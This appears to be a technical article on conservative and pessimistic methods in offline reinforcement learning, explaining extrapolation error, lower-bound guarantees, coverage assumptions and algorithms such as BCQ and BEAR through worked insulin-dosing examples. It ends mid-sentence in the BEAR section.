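# Conservative and pessimistic methods for learning from fixed datasets: how they limit exploitation of model errors, and where they fail

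## Why optimising a learned model exploits its errors

Offline learning means training a policy or a design from a fixed dataset, without new trials. Older papers call it batch learning. A program fits a model to the data, and an optimiser then searches for the policy or design that scores highest under the model. The model may be an estimate of long-run value, a simulator of an environment, a score for candidate designs, or a learned reward for training a language model. People use offline learning because live trials are often expensive or dangerous. Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, gives as examples wet-lab experiments in drug design and robots operating around humans.

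A fitted model is usually accurate near its data but can be wrong by any amount elsewhere. Unless something keeps the optimiser near the data, its search for the highest score tends to end on inputs whose scores are high by mistake. Conservative and pessimistic methods are designed to limit this. Most of them come from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good decisions from rewards.

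### The setting and its vocabulary

Suppose a hospital has several years of records on insulin dosing. Each hour, a clinician reads a patient's blood glucose and gives a dose. The state is the situation when a decision is made, here the glucose reading and facts such as the patient's weight. The action is the dose. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in each state, such as "ten units whenever the reading is high". The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the recorded actions, here the combined habits of many clinicians, which nobody wrote down.

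Each step brings a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. For example, the reward might be 1 for an hour in which glucose stays in the healthy range and 0 for any other hour. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred hours away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰ now, or about 0.37.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. A patient who stays in range for ever collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, which adds up to 100, so no true Q-value in this example can exceed 100. Nobody observes Q-values directly. Algorithms estimate them with the Bellman update, which takes one record (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) and moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

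r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy in training would choose in the next state. In Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this family, a′ is simply the action with the highest current estimate. If an hour brought a reward of 0 and led to a state whose best-looking dose has an estimate of 80, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is bootstrapping.

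Four of the five quantities in that update come from the record. The training algorithm supplies the fifth, a′, which may be a dose that no clinician ever gave.

If the clinicians gave only doses between 0 and 20 units, those doses are the support of the behaviour policy, the set of actions it chooses with non-zero probability. Sixty units lies outside it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a slightly wider term that covers any input where the training data are absent or very sparse. A dose that clinicians give once in ten thousand cases belongs to the support, but a dataset of a thousand records probably contains no instance of it, so the model's prediction for that dose is also an extrapolation. The error in such predictions is called extrapolation error. If larger insulin doses went with better readings up to 20 units, a fitted curve may keep rising beyond that range, and its highest predicted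 score may be at 60 units, a dose that could kill.

Uncertainty about what 60 units would do is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it. The variation among patients who all received ten units is not epistemic, since more records would measure it more precisely without reducing it.

The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, p, departs from another, q. It is the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the clinicians gave five units and ten units equally often, and a new policy gives ten units nine times out of ten and five units otherwise. The divergence of the new policy (p) from theirs (q) is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the new policy gives 60 units even occasionally, the divergence is infinite, because the clinicians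 never gave that dose and q is therefore zero.

### Selection turns random error into overestimation

Model errors that fall evenly on both sides of the truth are harmless until someone uses the scores to choose an option. Suppose a model scores ten untested options, all truly worth 0, with independent, normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score of an option picked at random is right on average, but the highest of the ten scores has an expected value of 1.53875, according to a University of Washington table of normal order statistics.

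With a hundred options, the expected maximum is about 2.51. The table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists an expected gap of 5.015 between the smallest and largest of a hundred draws, and by symmetry the expected maximum is half of that. The options are still worthless, and the maximum is higher only because the search had more errors to choose from. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where anyone who ranks alternatives by uncertain estimates and picks the top one should expect it to fall short of its estimate.

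In this example the inflated score does no damage, since every choice is equally bad. But suppose there is an eleventh option that thorough testing has shown to be worth 1. The chance that at least one of the ten untested options outscores it is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or about 82%, and whenever that happens the optimiser picks an option worth 0 over one worth 1. With a hundred untested options, this is almost certain.

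The example also assumes that all errors are of equal size, but a fitted model's errors are not. Suppose that ten options lie close to the data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while ten others lie far away and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and that all twenty are truly worth 0. One of the far-off options then gets the top score more than 99% of the time. The larger errors are enough to draw a search away from the data, even if nothing in the objective rewards unfamiliar options.

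Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reasoning to Q-learning, where the update itself selects the next action with the highest estimated value. They assumed errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε. If n actions are equally good, the highest estimate then overstates their common value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is two thirds of ε for five actions. The bias is largest in this case. It shrinks as the true values of the actions move apart, and it vanishes once the error range of the best action no longer overlaps that of the runner-up. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, than in games, where few moves are. *Maxmin Q-learning* points out that having more actions also makes it more likely that chance alone will make one estimate large.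 The number of candidate actions is unlimited when an action can take any value in a range, as with an insulin dose or the torque on a robot's joint.

### Bootstrapping compounds the error

A single overestimate of 1.54 might be tolerable. The Bellman update passes it on, though. Suppose that every true value is 0 to begin with, that the estimates start out correct, and that each update overstates the value of the next state by an amount e. After one round of updates the estimates are too high by 0.99e. Those inflated numbers then sit inside the targets of the following round, which overstates them by e once more, so the bias becomes 0.99 × (0.99e + e), or about 1.97e. In general the new bias is γ times the sum of the old bias and e. It stops growing when the two are equal:

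b = γ(b + e), and so b = γe / (1 − γ).

At a discount of 0.9 this comes to 9e, and at 0.99 to 99e. If e is the 1.54 from the ten options, the estimates at a discount of 0.99 settle about 152 too high, in a problem like the insulin one where no true value can exceed 100. A constant e is a simplification, because real errors vary from state to state and successive updates share some of them, but the mechanism is general. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), a survey of the theory of offline reinforcement learning, attributes the compounding to the same cause, which is that reinforcement learning fits its model to targets computed partly from its own estimates, whereas ordinary supervised learning uses observed targets.

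Inflation harms the policy only if it is uneven enough to change the ranking of the actions, but Thrun and Schwartz's analysis shows that very little unevenness can be enough. They considered tasks with a single reward of 1 at a goal. A state's value falls by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, so neighbouring states have nearly the same value and a small error can put them in the wrong order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions at each, they calculated that under unfavourable conditions Q-learning should fail unless ε stays below 0.00943, less than one per cent of the reward.

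They then trained a simulated robot to get past an obstacle to a goal, using six kinds of function approximator. Even with the best one, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the weaker ones, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. Deep neural networks have not solved the problem. According to *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), overestimation remains pervasive in reinforcement learning, and bootstrapping from imperfect estimates can make it persist throughout training.

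### Why trial corrects these errors and a fixed dataset cannot

Thrun and Schwartz's robot could gather new experience as it learned, so overestimation does not depend on a fixed dataset, but a fixed dataset prevents the learner from using new experience to correct it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three settings. In online learning, the policy learns from data it has just collected. In classic off-policy learning, the algorithm also keeps old data in a replay buffer, and each new policy adds its own experience. In offline learning, the policy learns from a dataset collected once and does not act in the environment until training is over.

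An online agent tends to correct its own overestimates, because it takes the actions it overrates, gets less reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observe that such errors may even be useful online, since they lead the agent to try states and actions it knows little about, a strategy known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. An offline agent that overrates a 60-unit dose of insulin can't try that dose during training, and no record contradicts the estimate, so the next update bootstraps from it again.

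More data of the same kind does not help, because another million records of doses under 20 units would contain no more information about a dose of 60 than the first million did. Checking the model against held-out records, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not help either. Those records come from the same behaviour policy, so a model can predict them very well and still be badly wrong about the doses the optimiser selects. Fujimoto and colleagues note that giving more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would do also fails when there are no such records.

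Their appendix gives a tiny example in which all this happens without noise and with perfect demonstrations. There are two states and two actions. In state 0, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, action 0 earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The dataset consists of these two steps, which together are the optimal behaviour. The algorithm, kernel-based reinforcement learning, values an action by averaging the recorded results of that action, with more weight on records from similar states. Each action has only one record, so it gets the same value in both states. At a discount of 0.99, action 1 is valued at about 50.25 and action 0 at about 49.75. Both values are correct for the steps in the data. But the algorithm also assigns 50.25 to action 1 in state 1, a step that is not in the data and that earns nothing and leaves the agent in state 1. The resulting policy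 prefers action 1 everywhere, so it collects one reward and then stays in state 1 forever.

### The experiments that named extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the term "extrapolation error" and attributed the error to several related causes. The simplest is missing data, where the update uses an estimated value for an action that resembles nothing in the dataset. Another is that outcome frequencies in a finite dataset differ from the true probabilities. If an action has two possible outcomes and both of its recorded trials happened to go well, the action looks safe in the data. A third is that the fitting procedure weights every record equally, so the situations that the behaviour policy visited most have the greatest influence on the fit. A policy that mostly visits other situations gets poor estimates even where some data exist.

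One experiment tested how much this matters in practice by training a standard off-policy algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), without letting it interact with the environment. DDPG trains two neural networks: a critic that estimates the Q-function, and an actor that outputs whichever action the critic rates highest. The actor therefore optimises against a learned model. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward.

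They built three datasets, each with a DDPG agent acting as the behaviour policy:

- For the "final buffer" dataset, an agent trained for a million steps with a large amount of random noise added to its actions, and the researchers kept everything it experienced. The aim was wide coverage. A second agent with fresh random weights then learned from the store.
- In the "concurrent" setting, two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing store of experience. One of them acted, with a smaller amount of noise, and supplied all the data.
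- For the "imitation" dataset, a fully trained agent served as the expert and recorded a million steps of its own behaviour.

The agent without access to the environment did much worse than the behaviour agent in all three experiments. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because it rules out most of the ordinary explanations. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, and the conference slides give the only difference as one agent interacting with the environment while the other never did. There was still a large performance gap in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the small mismatch between two agents starting from different random weights was enough to cause extrapolation error.

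They also compared the critic's predictions with the returns the policy achieved. They estimated the true value by drawing 100 state-action pairs from the dataset, running the current policy from each one to the end of the episode, and adding up the discounted rewards. The critic's estimates were unstable or diverged on all three datasets. In the concurrent setting they diverged, while the acting agent's estimates stayed very stable, although it trained on the same data. The critic's estimates were highly unstable even on the broad final-buffer data.

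On the expert data, the estimates diverged rapidly and the agent failed to learn at all. An expert repeats good actions and seldom shows what bad ones lead to, so almost any departure from its behaviour is OOD. The actor soon found departures that the critic wrongly rated above the expert's own choices.

These results cover one algorithm over five random seeds, and they do not separate the causes listed in the paper. The pattern does extend beyond Hopper to the other simulated robots in the paper's appendix. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), tested existing algorithms on several Atari video games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions instead of a continuous range. They did worse than both the behaviour policy and a standard agent trained online, and the strongest performers also had stable value estimates. But Fujimoto and colleagues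 found that plain DDPG could learn two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from just 5,000 steps of random behaviour. Random actions cover nearly all of a space that small. Success depended on how well the data covered the actions the optimiser might choose, and skilled behaviour in the data did not make up for poor coverage.

Later methods respond in one of two ways or combine them. The first restricts the optimiser to actions that resemble the data, as in batch-constrained Q-learning, Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy. The second lets the optimiser search freely but lowers the model's estimates where data is sparse, so that unfamiliar options no longer look attractive. Kumar calls a version of this conservative value estimation.

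## The case for pessimism: lower bounds and data coverage

A small example shows why it can make sense to lower estimates where data are sparse. Option A succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, a mean of 0.60, and option B succeeded in both of its 2 trials, a mean of 1.00. A greedy rule picks B, which has the higher mean, while a pessimistic rule picks A, which has the higher lower bound, meaning the lowest success rate that the data leave reasonably plausible.

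Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a bound. In the form used by Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, the mean of n independent results between 0 and 1 lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) this margin is 0.043 for A and 0.960 for B. The lower bounds are therefore 0.557 and 0.040, and the pessimistic rule takes A.

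Either rule can choose the worse option. If B's true success rate is 30%, it will still succeed in both trials 9% of the time, and the greedy rule then loses 0.30 per use. If B's true rate is 90%, it will usually succeed in both trials, but the pessimistic rule stays with A and loses 0.30 per use. B would need ten successes out of ten, or eighteen out of twenty, before its lower bound passed A's. An online learner could collect those trials, and an optimistic one would add the margin instead of subtracting it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as this optimistic strategy with the sign reversed, and notes the drawback that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

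In return, if both intervals hold, the pessimistic rule cannot do much worse than any well-tested option. The chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as any other option's lower bound. That other bound is at most two margins below the other option's true value, because the option's mean may be one margin too low and the rule subtracts another. The loss against any option is therefore at most twice that option's margin. This limit is 0.086 against A and 1.92 against B, though the second figure is uninformative because no loss here can exceed 1. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give this proof in one line and regard the result as folklore.

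### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the rule to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, applies to tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. It starts at the last step, after which nothing more can be earned, and works backwards:

1. Estimate, from the data, the expected reward of each action in each state plus the value already computed for the state that follows.
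2. Subtract a penalty u(s, a), which is large where the data are thin, and clip the result to the range of returns still possible.
3. Choose the action with the highest penalised estimate in each state.
4. Take that penalised estimate as the value of the state, move one step back, and repeat.

Suppose that in the last hour of insulin dosing, a familiar dose has an estimated value of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.05, while an untried dose has an estimated value of 1.00 and a penalty of 0.90. Subtracting the penalties leaves 0.75 for the familiar dose and 0.10 for the untried one, so the state gets a value of 0.75. Bootstrapping then uses 0.75, rather than the inflated 1.00, to estimate values for the hour before.

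The penalty u(s, a) must be large enough to cover the error of the estimate. Jin and colleagues require that, with high probability, the estimate in the first step of the list is within u(s, a) of its correct value for every state, action and time step at once. When states and actions are few enough to count, a penalty proportional to 1/√n is enough, where n is the number of records of that action in that state. For linear models, which describe each state and action by a list of features, the penalty depends on how well the features in the dataset cover those of the state and action being evaluated.

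A valid penalty can still be much too large. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a Hoeffding-style penalty, which scales with H/√n, with a Bernstein-style one, which replaces H with the standard deviation of the reward plus the next state's value. If H = 100 steps and that standard deviation is 5, the main term of the Bernstein penalty is about 20 times smaller.

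The guarantee follows from applying the same reasoning as for A and B at each step, working backwards from the last. If the penalties are valid, no penalised estimate exceeds its correct value, so the algorithm does not overrate the action it chooses at the last step. The estimate one step earlier then builds on a value that is not too high, and the same holds at each step back to the start. The learned policy is therefore worth at least as much as the algorithm estimates.

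Now take any other policy π for comparison. In each state, the algorithm's chosen action has a penalised estimate at least as high as that of π's action, and the estimate for π's action is at most 2u(s, a) too low. The gap between π's true value and the algorithm's estimate is therefore at most 2u(s, a) at this step, plus the expected gap in the state to which π goes next. Adding up these gaps until the end gives

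value of π − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 × the expected sum of u(s, a) along π's own path.

If π runs for ten steps with a penalty of 0.05 at each, the learned policy is at most 1.0 worse than π, out of a possible 10. Jin and colleagues state the bound only for the optimal policy, but the argument doesn't depend on π being optimal.

The right-hand side includes penalties only along the path of the comparison policy π. Without pessimism, errors along the learned policy's path also count toward the bound, and selection inflates those errors. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. Subtracting the penalty removes it from the bound. Thousands of records of bad dosing therefore do no harm as long as the data also cover good dosing, and the learned policy can outperform the clinicians whose records it uses.

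Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable. Jin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, every algorithm has some problem on which the ratio of its expected loss to the uncertainty along the optimal path is at least a fixed constant. Their own upper bound exceeds this limit by a factor that grows with the number of features and the length of the task.

### Measuring coverage

A policy's coverage coefficient, or concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the share of time the policy spends on a pair to that pair's share of the records. If a policy spends 30% of its time on a pair that makes up 3% of the records, the ratio for that pair is 10. The coefficient is infinite if the policy ever does something that the data-collecting process never does. In Jiang and Xie's error bounds for estimating a policy's value, the coefficient C appears as √(C/n),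 where n is the number of records, so a policy with C = 10 needs ten times as many records as one with C = 1 for the same precision.

The ratio compares single steps rather than whole histories, which can make it much smaller. Jiang and Xie consider a problem with one state and two actions, in which the behaviour policy picks either action at random. If the new policy always takes the first action for 20 steps, only about one recorded sequence in a million matches it at every step, and methods that reweight whole sequences need proportionally more data. But half of all recorded steps show the first action, so the coefficient is just 2.

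Much of the older theory assumed all-policy coverage, in which a single finite bound applies to every candidate policy's coefficient. For insulin, this would require records of 60-unit doses in every state that any dosing rule could lead to. Pessimistic value iteration needs only single-policy coverage. The data must cover one good policy, but the algorithm does not need to be told which one.

A model's structure can relax the requirement further. If the values are linear in some features, data that vary along the same features as the policy's behaviour can suffice even where the raw ratio is infinite. Records of 8 and 12 units may inform estimates for 10 units if the linear model is right. Other coefficients average the ratio instead of taking its maximum. For example, the average of the squared ratio over the data equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, which some methods for training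 language models use as a penalty.

### Pessimism about a whole policy

Subtracting a penalty separately in every state can be more pessimistic than the data warrant. Suppose a policy leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the data show that one state is worth 10 and the other 0, but not which is which. The lowest plausible value of each state is 0, so a state-by-state lower bound gives the policy a value of 0, even though the policy is worth 5 in either case.

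*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by considering each candidate Q-function as a whole. For each policy, the method collects all the Q-functions in the model class that come close to satisfying the Bellman equation on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it at the starting state, then selects the policy with the highest score. In the example, it would value the policy at 5.

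Their guarantee holds against any policy in the class and splits the loss into two parts. The part from well-covered states and actions shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The other part comes from states and actions outside the data, and it is small if the comparison policy seldom goes there or if the surviving Q-functions give similar values there. Poor coverage therefore adds little to the loss when the model class allows only small differences between those Q-functions. For linear models with few actions, Xie and colleagues need less data than Jin and colleagues, by a factor of roughly the number of features. The basic method is impractical to compute because it searches over all policies and all Q-functions, so they also give a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

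### What the guarantees assume

Pessimism requires a valid uncertainty bound. If an interval is too narrow, the lower bound may lie above the true value, and the optimiser's curse returns. Ordinary 95% intervals are not enough, because among 1,000 options up to 50 could fail on average. When Hoeffding's formula applies, making all the intervals hold at once requires only moderately wider margins. For 10,000 options at an overall confidence of 95%, each margin grows by a factor of 1.87. Neural networks are harder because they have no comparable formula. Xie and colleagues describe a reliable measure of uncertainty for general function classes as highly nontrivial to obtain, so the penalties used in practice are mostly approximations without proofs.

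The bound also requires the data to come from the environment in which the policy will act, although Jin and colleagues allow the data collector to choose actions in any way, even adversarially.

**Realisability** means that the function class includes the correct Q-function. If it does not, the data can rule out every good approximation, and the lowest remaining estimate is then no longer a lower bound. In Xie and colleagues' bound, this misfit adds an error term that does not shrink as the dataset grows. At a discount factor of 0.99, the formula multiplies that term by 100.

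Methods based on the Bellman update usually need a stronger condition called completeness, which requires that applying the update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that, without completeness, repeated fitting can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter model that can represent the true values exactly.

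A two-state example shows why. Suppose all rewards are 0, both states lead to the second state, and the model assigns them the values w and 2w. The true values are both 0, which the model can represent with w = 0. The Bellman update gives both states the target 2γw, but the model can't assign them equal values unless both are 0. A least-squares fit that weights the two states equally multiplies w by 6γ/5. At a discount of 0.99, w therefore grows by about 19% per round without limit, unless it starts at 0.

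Completeness is also hard to satisfy. In supervised learning, a modeller can enlarge a function class that seems too small. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that in offline reinforcement learning a richer class may violate completeness more severely, because the update of every added function must also be in the class.

**Coverage of some good policy.** The guarantee limits how far the learned policy can fall short of another policy, and the limit is tighter when the data cover that other policy well. If the data cover only mediocre policies, the learned policy is guaranteed only to be mediocre. Xie and colleagues describe this type of guarantee as "best effort", meaning that the learned policy is near-optimal when coverage is good and may be no better than the behaviour policy when coverage is very poor. In the case where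 B truly succeeds 90% of the time, for example, the pessimistic rule picks the worse option even though every premise holds except coverage of the better one.

### Coverage and realisability are not enough

Collecting broader data does not, in general, remove the need for completeness. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). They constructed a family of problems with two actions and two candidate Q-functions, and these two include the correct function for every policy. The coverage coefficient is at most 16 for all policies. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, loses a fixed fraction of the maximum return on at least one of the problems.

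With a billion states, S^(1/3) is only 1,000. But states described by images or text can number far more than 10³⁰⁰, whose cube root is 10¹⁰⁰. The amount of data an efficient method needs should depend on the complexity of the model class, which here contains just two functions, and not on the number of states.

The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, meaning that the dataset in the construction includes states no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter, and a small dataset contains too little information to tell the two apart. Because real data usually come from running some policy, Foster and colleagues also proved a version in which every recorded state is reachable, though many are very unlikely at the time steps that matter. The required number of records then grows either polynomially with the number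 of states, or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the task.

These results apply to every offline algorithm, so they give no reason to replace pessimism with another rule. They also describe worst cases. The linear models that Jin and colleagues analyse satisfy completeness, so the results do not apply to them. For a neural network fitted to a practical problem, usually nobody can check whether completeness holds even approximately.

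### Optimism can meet the same standard

Xiao and colleagues questioned whether pessimism has any special claim even in the simplest setting, a single choice among several options with a fixed number of past trials each. They studied rules that pick the option with the highest value of

observed mean + α/√n,

where n is the number of trials of that option. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic one. They judged each rule first by the minimax standard, which looks only at its expected loss in the worst possible problem. Provided that α is not too large in either direction, all these rules achieve the best possible worst case up to a logarithmic factor.

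This is because the worst case depends on the option with the fewest trials. The pessimistic rule tends to miss that option when it is actually the best, and the optimistic rule tends to pick it when it is actually bad. In the A and B example, the result under the minimax standard depends on B's two trials, and A's thousand trials do not improve it.

A stricter standard compares a rule's loss with the best achievable loss on each problem. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can stay within a constant factor of that benchmark. Their proof uses pairs of mirror-image problems with two options. A rule that leans towards one option does extremely well on one problem and poorly on its mirror image, and the ratio between the losses grows without limit as data accumulate. But the losses in these problems become tiny, so the result concerns relative performance more than practical harm.

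In simulations by Xiao and colleagues with 100 options, the pessimistic rule did best when the past trials concentrated on the best option or on the tenth best. The optimistic rule did best when the good options had very few trials and the others had more. Datasets of the second type seem less common, and a calculation in the same paper gives some support for this. Suppose a random subset of the options has been tried very often and each of the others once. With ten options, five of them well tried, the pessimistic rule has a better loss bound than the optimistic rule with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two options, the figure is only 50%. The calculation compares bounds, not actual losses, and real data collectors do not choose options at random.

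Pessimism does outperform the greedy and optimistic rules under a criterion that accounts for how informative the data are about the best option. The criterion divides each rule's loss by the expected error of a good estimate of the best option's value when the best option is already known. This error measures how hard the problem is. Xiao and colleagues proved that the ratio for the pessimistic rule never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio exceeds this limit in some problems, whatever the constant.

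Suppose that, of the two options from the beginning, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 30%. The pessimistic rule keeps choosing A, but the greedy rule picks B whenever both of B's trials succeed. The greedy rule's expected loss therefore stays at about 0.09 × 0.30 = 0.027 however many times A is tried. The error in estimating A's value shrinks towards zero, so the ratio of the loss to that error grows without limit.

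Jin and colleagues' optimality result also measures the loss against the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. The statistical case for pessimism therefore depends on expecting the data to be informative about good behaviour. That expectation is reasonable for records of competent clinicians but less so for a log of failed experiments. Someone with firm beliefs about how the data arose could instead average over plausible environments, which is the Bayesian alternative to worst-case reasoning.

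A decision-maker's preferences can also justify pessimism. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms, including aversion to uncertainty, acts as if maximising the worst plausible outcome. A hospital might well accept those axioms when choosing insulin doses, even if a company testing web-page designs would not.

### When every candidate scores zero

Pessimism can also fail on a problem that another method solves. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a language model that generates several candidate responses to a prompt, from which a learned rule must pick a good one. The rule is learned from past prompts whose candidates are labeled good (1) or bad (0). Each response has at least some fixed chance of being good, so a large enough set of candidates almost certainly contains a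 good one.

The pessimistic rule in their analysis keeps every reward function that agrees with the training data and rates at least one of the new candidates as good. It then gives each candidate the lowest reward that any of these functions assigns to it. This works well in some cases, such as their example in which the possible responses have a fixed order and, for each prompt, all responses up to an unknown cut-off are good. If any candidate is good, the earliest one in the order must be, and it is the only one the pessimistic rule is sure to accept. No good-or-bad labelling fixed before the candidates appear can reliably identify a good candidate in this example.

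Their counterexample has two possible responses, P and Q. On every prompt except one, P is good and Q may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, Q is good and P may be bad. Suppose the training data have not revealed which prompt is the exception, and a new prompt arrives with both P and Q among the candidates. Under some of the reward functions still consistent with the data, only P is good. Under others, this prompt is the exception and only Q is good. The lowest reward is therefore 0 for both responses, so the pessimistic rule has no basis for choosing between them.

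Yet choosing P on every unfamiliar prompt would almost always be right. If the exceptional prompt is common, it will probably appear in the training data, and if it is rare, an error on it does little harm. The pointwise minimum does not reflect this because it is taken separately for each response, so a single unfavourable function can rule a response out, however unlikely the exception is at that prompt.

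Hanneke and colleagues' own procedure does learn the task. It trains a model to compare two responses to the same prompt, using only pairs of one good and one bad response. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose 3 of 10 candidates are good and the model compares every good candidate with every bad one correctly. Each good candidate then wins at least 7 times and each bad one at most 6 times, so the winner is good even if the model makes errors when comparing two good or two bad candidates.

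The example seems to count mainly against taking the minimum separately for each response, although Hanneke and colleagues present it as a failure of the pessimism principle. A lower bound on the average reward of a complete selection rule, similar to Xie and colleagues' method, would favour the rule "choose P unless the data show otherwise", because no remaining reward function makes that rule wrong on more than one prompt.

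## Restricting the policy to actions the data support

A learner that chooses only actions the data support has less need for the uncertainty bounds that pessimism requires. If the data don't support a 60-unit dose of insulin, for example, the estimate for that dose can be badly wrong without doing harm, because neither the policy nor the Bellman update uses it.

The simplest version suits problems with few enough states and actions to list. Fujimoto and colleagues change Q-learning only by restricting the update's choice of best next action to actions that the dataset records in the next state. This solves the two-state example from their appendix, because the update no longer uses the false value of action 1 in state 1, and the policy returns to state 0 for the next reward.

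If every action always has the same result in a given state, this rule provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof also requires the dataset to include an action taken from every non-terminal state it reaches, which is true when it consists of whole episodes. The guarantee does not cover actions with random outcomes, because the frequencies of those outcomes in the data may be misleading.

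### Batch-constrained Q-learning

When states are continuous, the same state almost never occurs twice, so the learner can't look up which actions the data contain. The full version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) uses a generative model instead, a network that learns to produce actions like those in the data for any given state. The input is the usual set of records, and training repeats four steps:

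1. Fit the generative model to the recorded actions.
2. For the next state in each record, draw n candidate actions from the generative model. A second network shifts each candidate by at most Φ towards a higher Q-value.
3. Value each candidate with two Q-networks, giving more weight to the lower estimate, and put the best candidate's value into the Bellman target.
4. Train both Q-networks towards that target, and train the shifting network to raise the Q-value.

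If the lower estimate has a weight of 0.75 and the networks' estimates for a dose are 60 and 80, the combined value is 65. The learned policy draws and shifts n candidates in the same way, then takes the one with the highest Q-value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, this is behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose clinicians give the best dose 5% of the time, and the generative model wrongly proposes an unsupported dose 1% of the time. Among ten candidates, the best dose has a 40% chance of appearing and an unsupported one has a chance of about 10%. With a hundred candidates, the chances are 99% and 63%. A larger n makes rare good actions easier to find, but it also adds more of the generative model's mistakes to the candidates the Q-function ranks.

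Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on their three kinds of dataset and on a fourth, collected from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. The only method that did better was behavioural cloning, on the clean expert data. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* later reported that, in Atari tests where a single policy had produced all the data, even methods designed for offline learning failed to outperform that policy.

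### Matching the distribution or staying in the support

A distribution constraint requires the new policy to choose each action about as often as the behaviour policy did. A support constraint only forbids actions that the behaviour policy would not choose, and the new policy can choose the rest at any frequency.

If clinicians gave the best dose 5% of the time, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, from their behaviour. This policy satisfies a support constraint, because the clinicians sometimes gave that dose. Under a KL limit of 0.5 nats, a policy could give the best dose at most 38% of the time, however strong the evidence for it.

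Distribution constraints keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, which limits performance when the behaviour policy is poor. Kumar et al. (2019) point out in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that if the behaviour policy is nearly random, the learned policy must be nearly random too, even when the data contain enough information to find a good one.

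In practice a support constraint needs a threshold, since an action with a tiny probability may never appear in the data. Kumar and colleagues consider all policies that avoid actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is below ε. An ε of 1% would allow the 5% dose, and an ε of 10% would exclude it. Their bound on the loss has two terms. The first, for errors on poorly covered states and actions, grows as ε falls. The second, for good actions that the constraint rules out, shrinks as ε falls. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the first term by 9,900 and the second by 100.

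### BEAR

Bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR) is Kumar and colleagues' attempt to apply a support constraint when the behaviour policy is unknown. It takes the same records as BCQ and trains several Q-functions and an actor. The constraint uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that the algorithm can calculate from samples of actions without knowing their probabilities. A kernel function rates how similar two actions are, and the squared distance is

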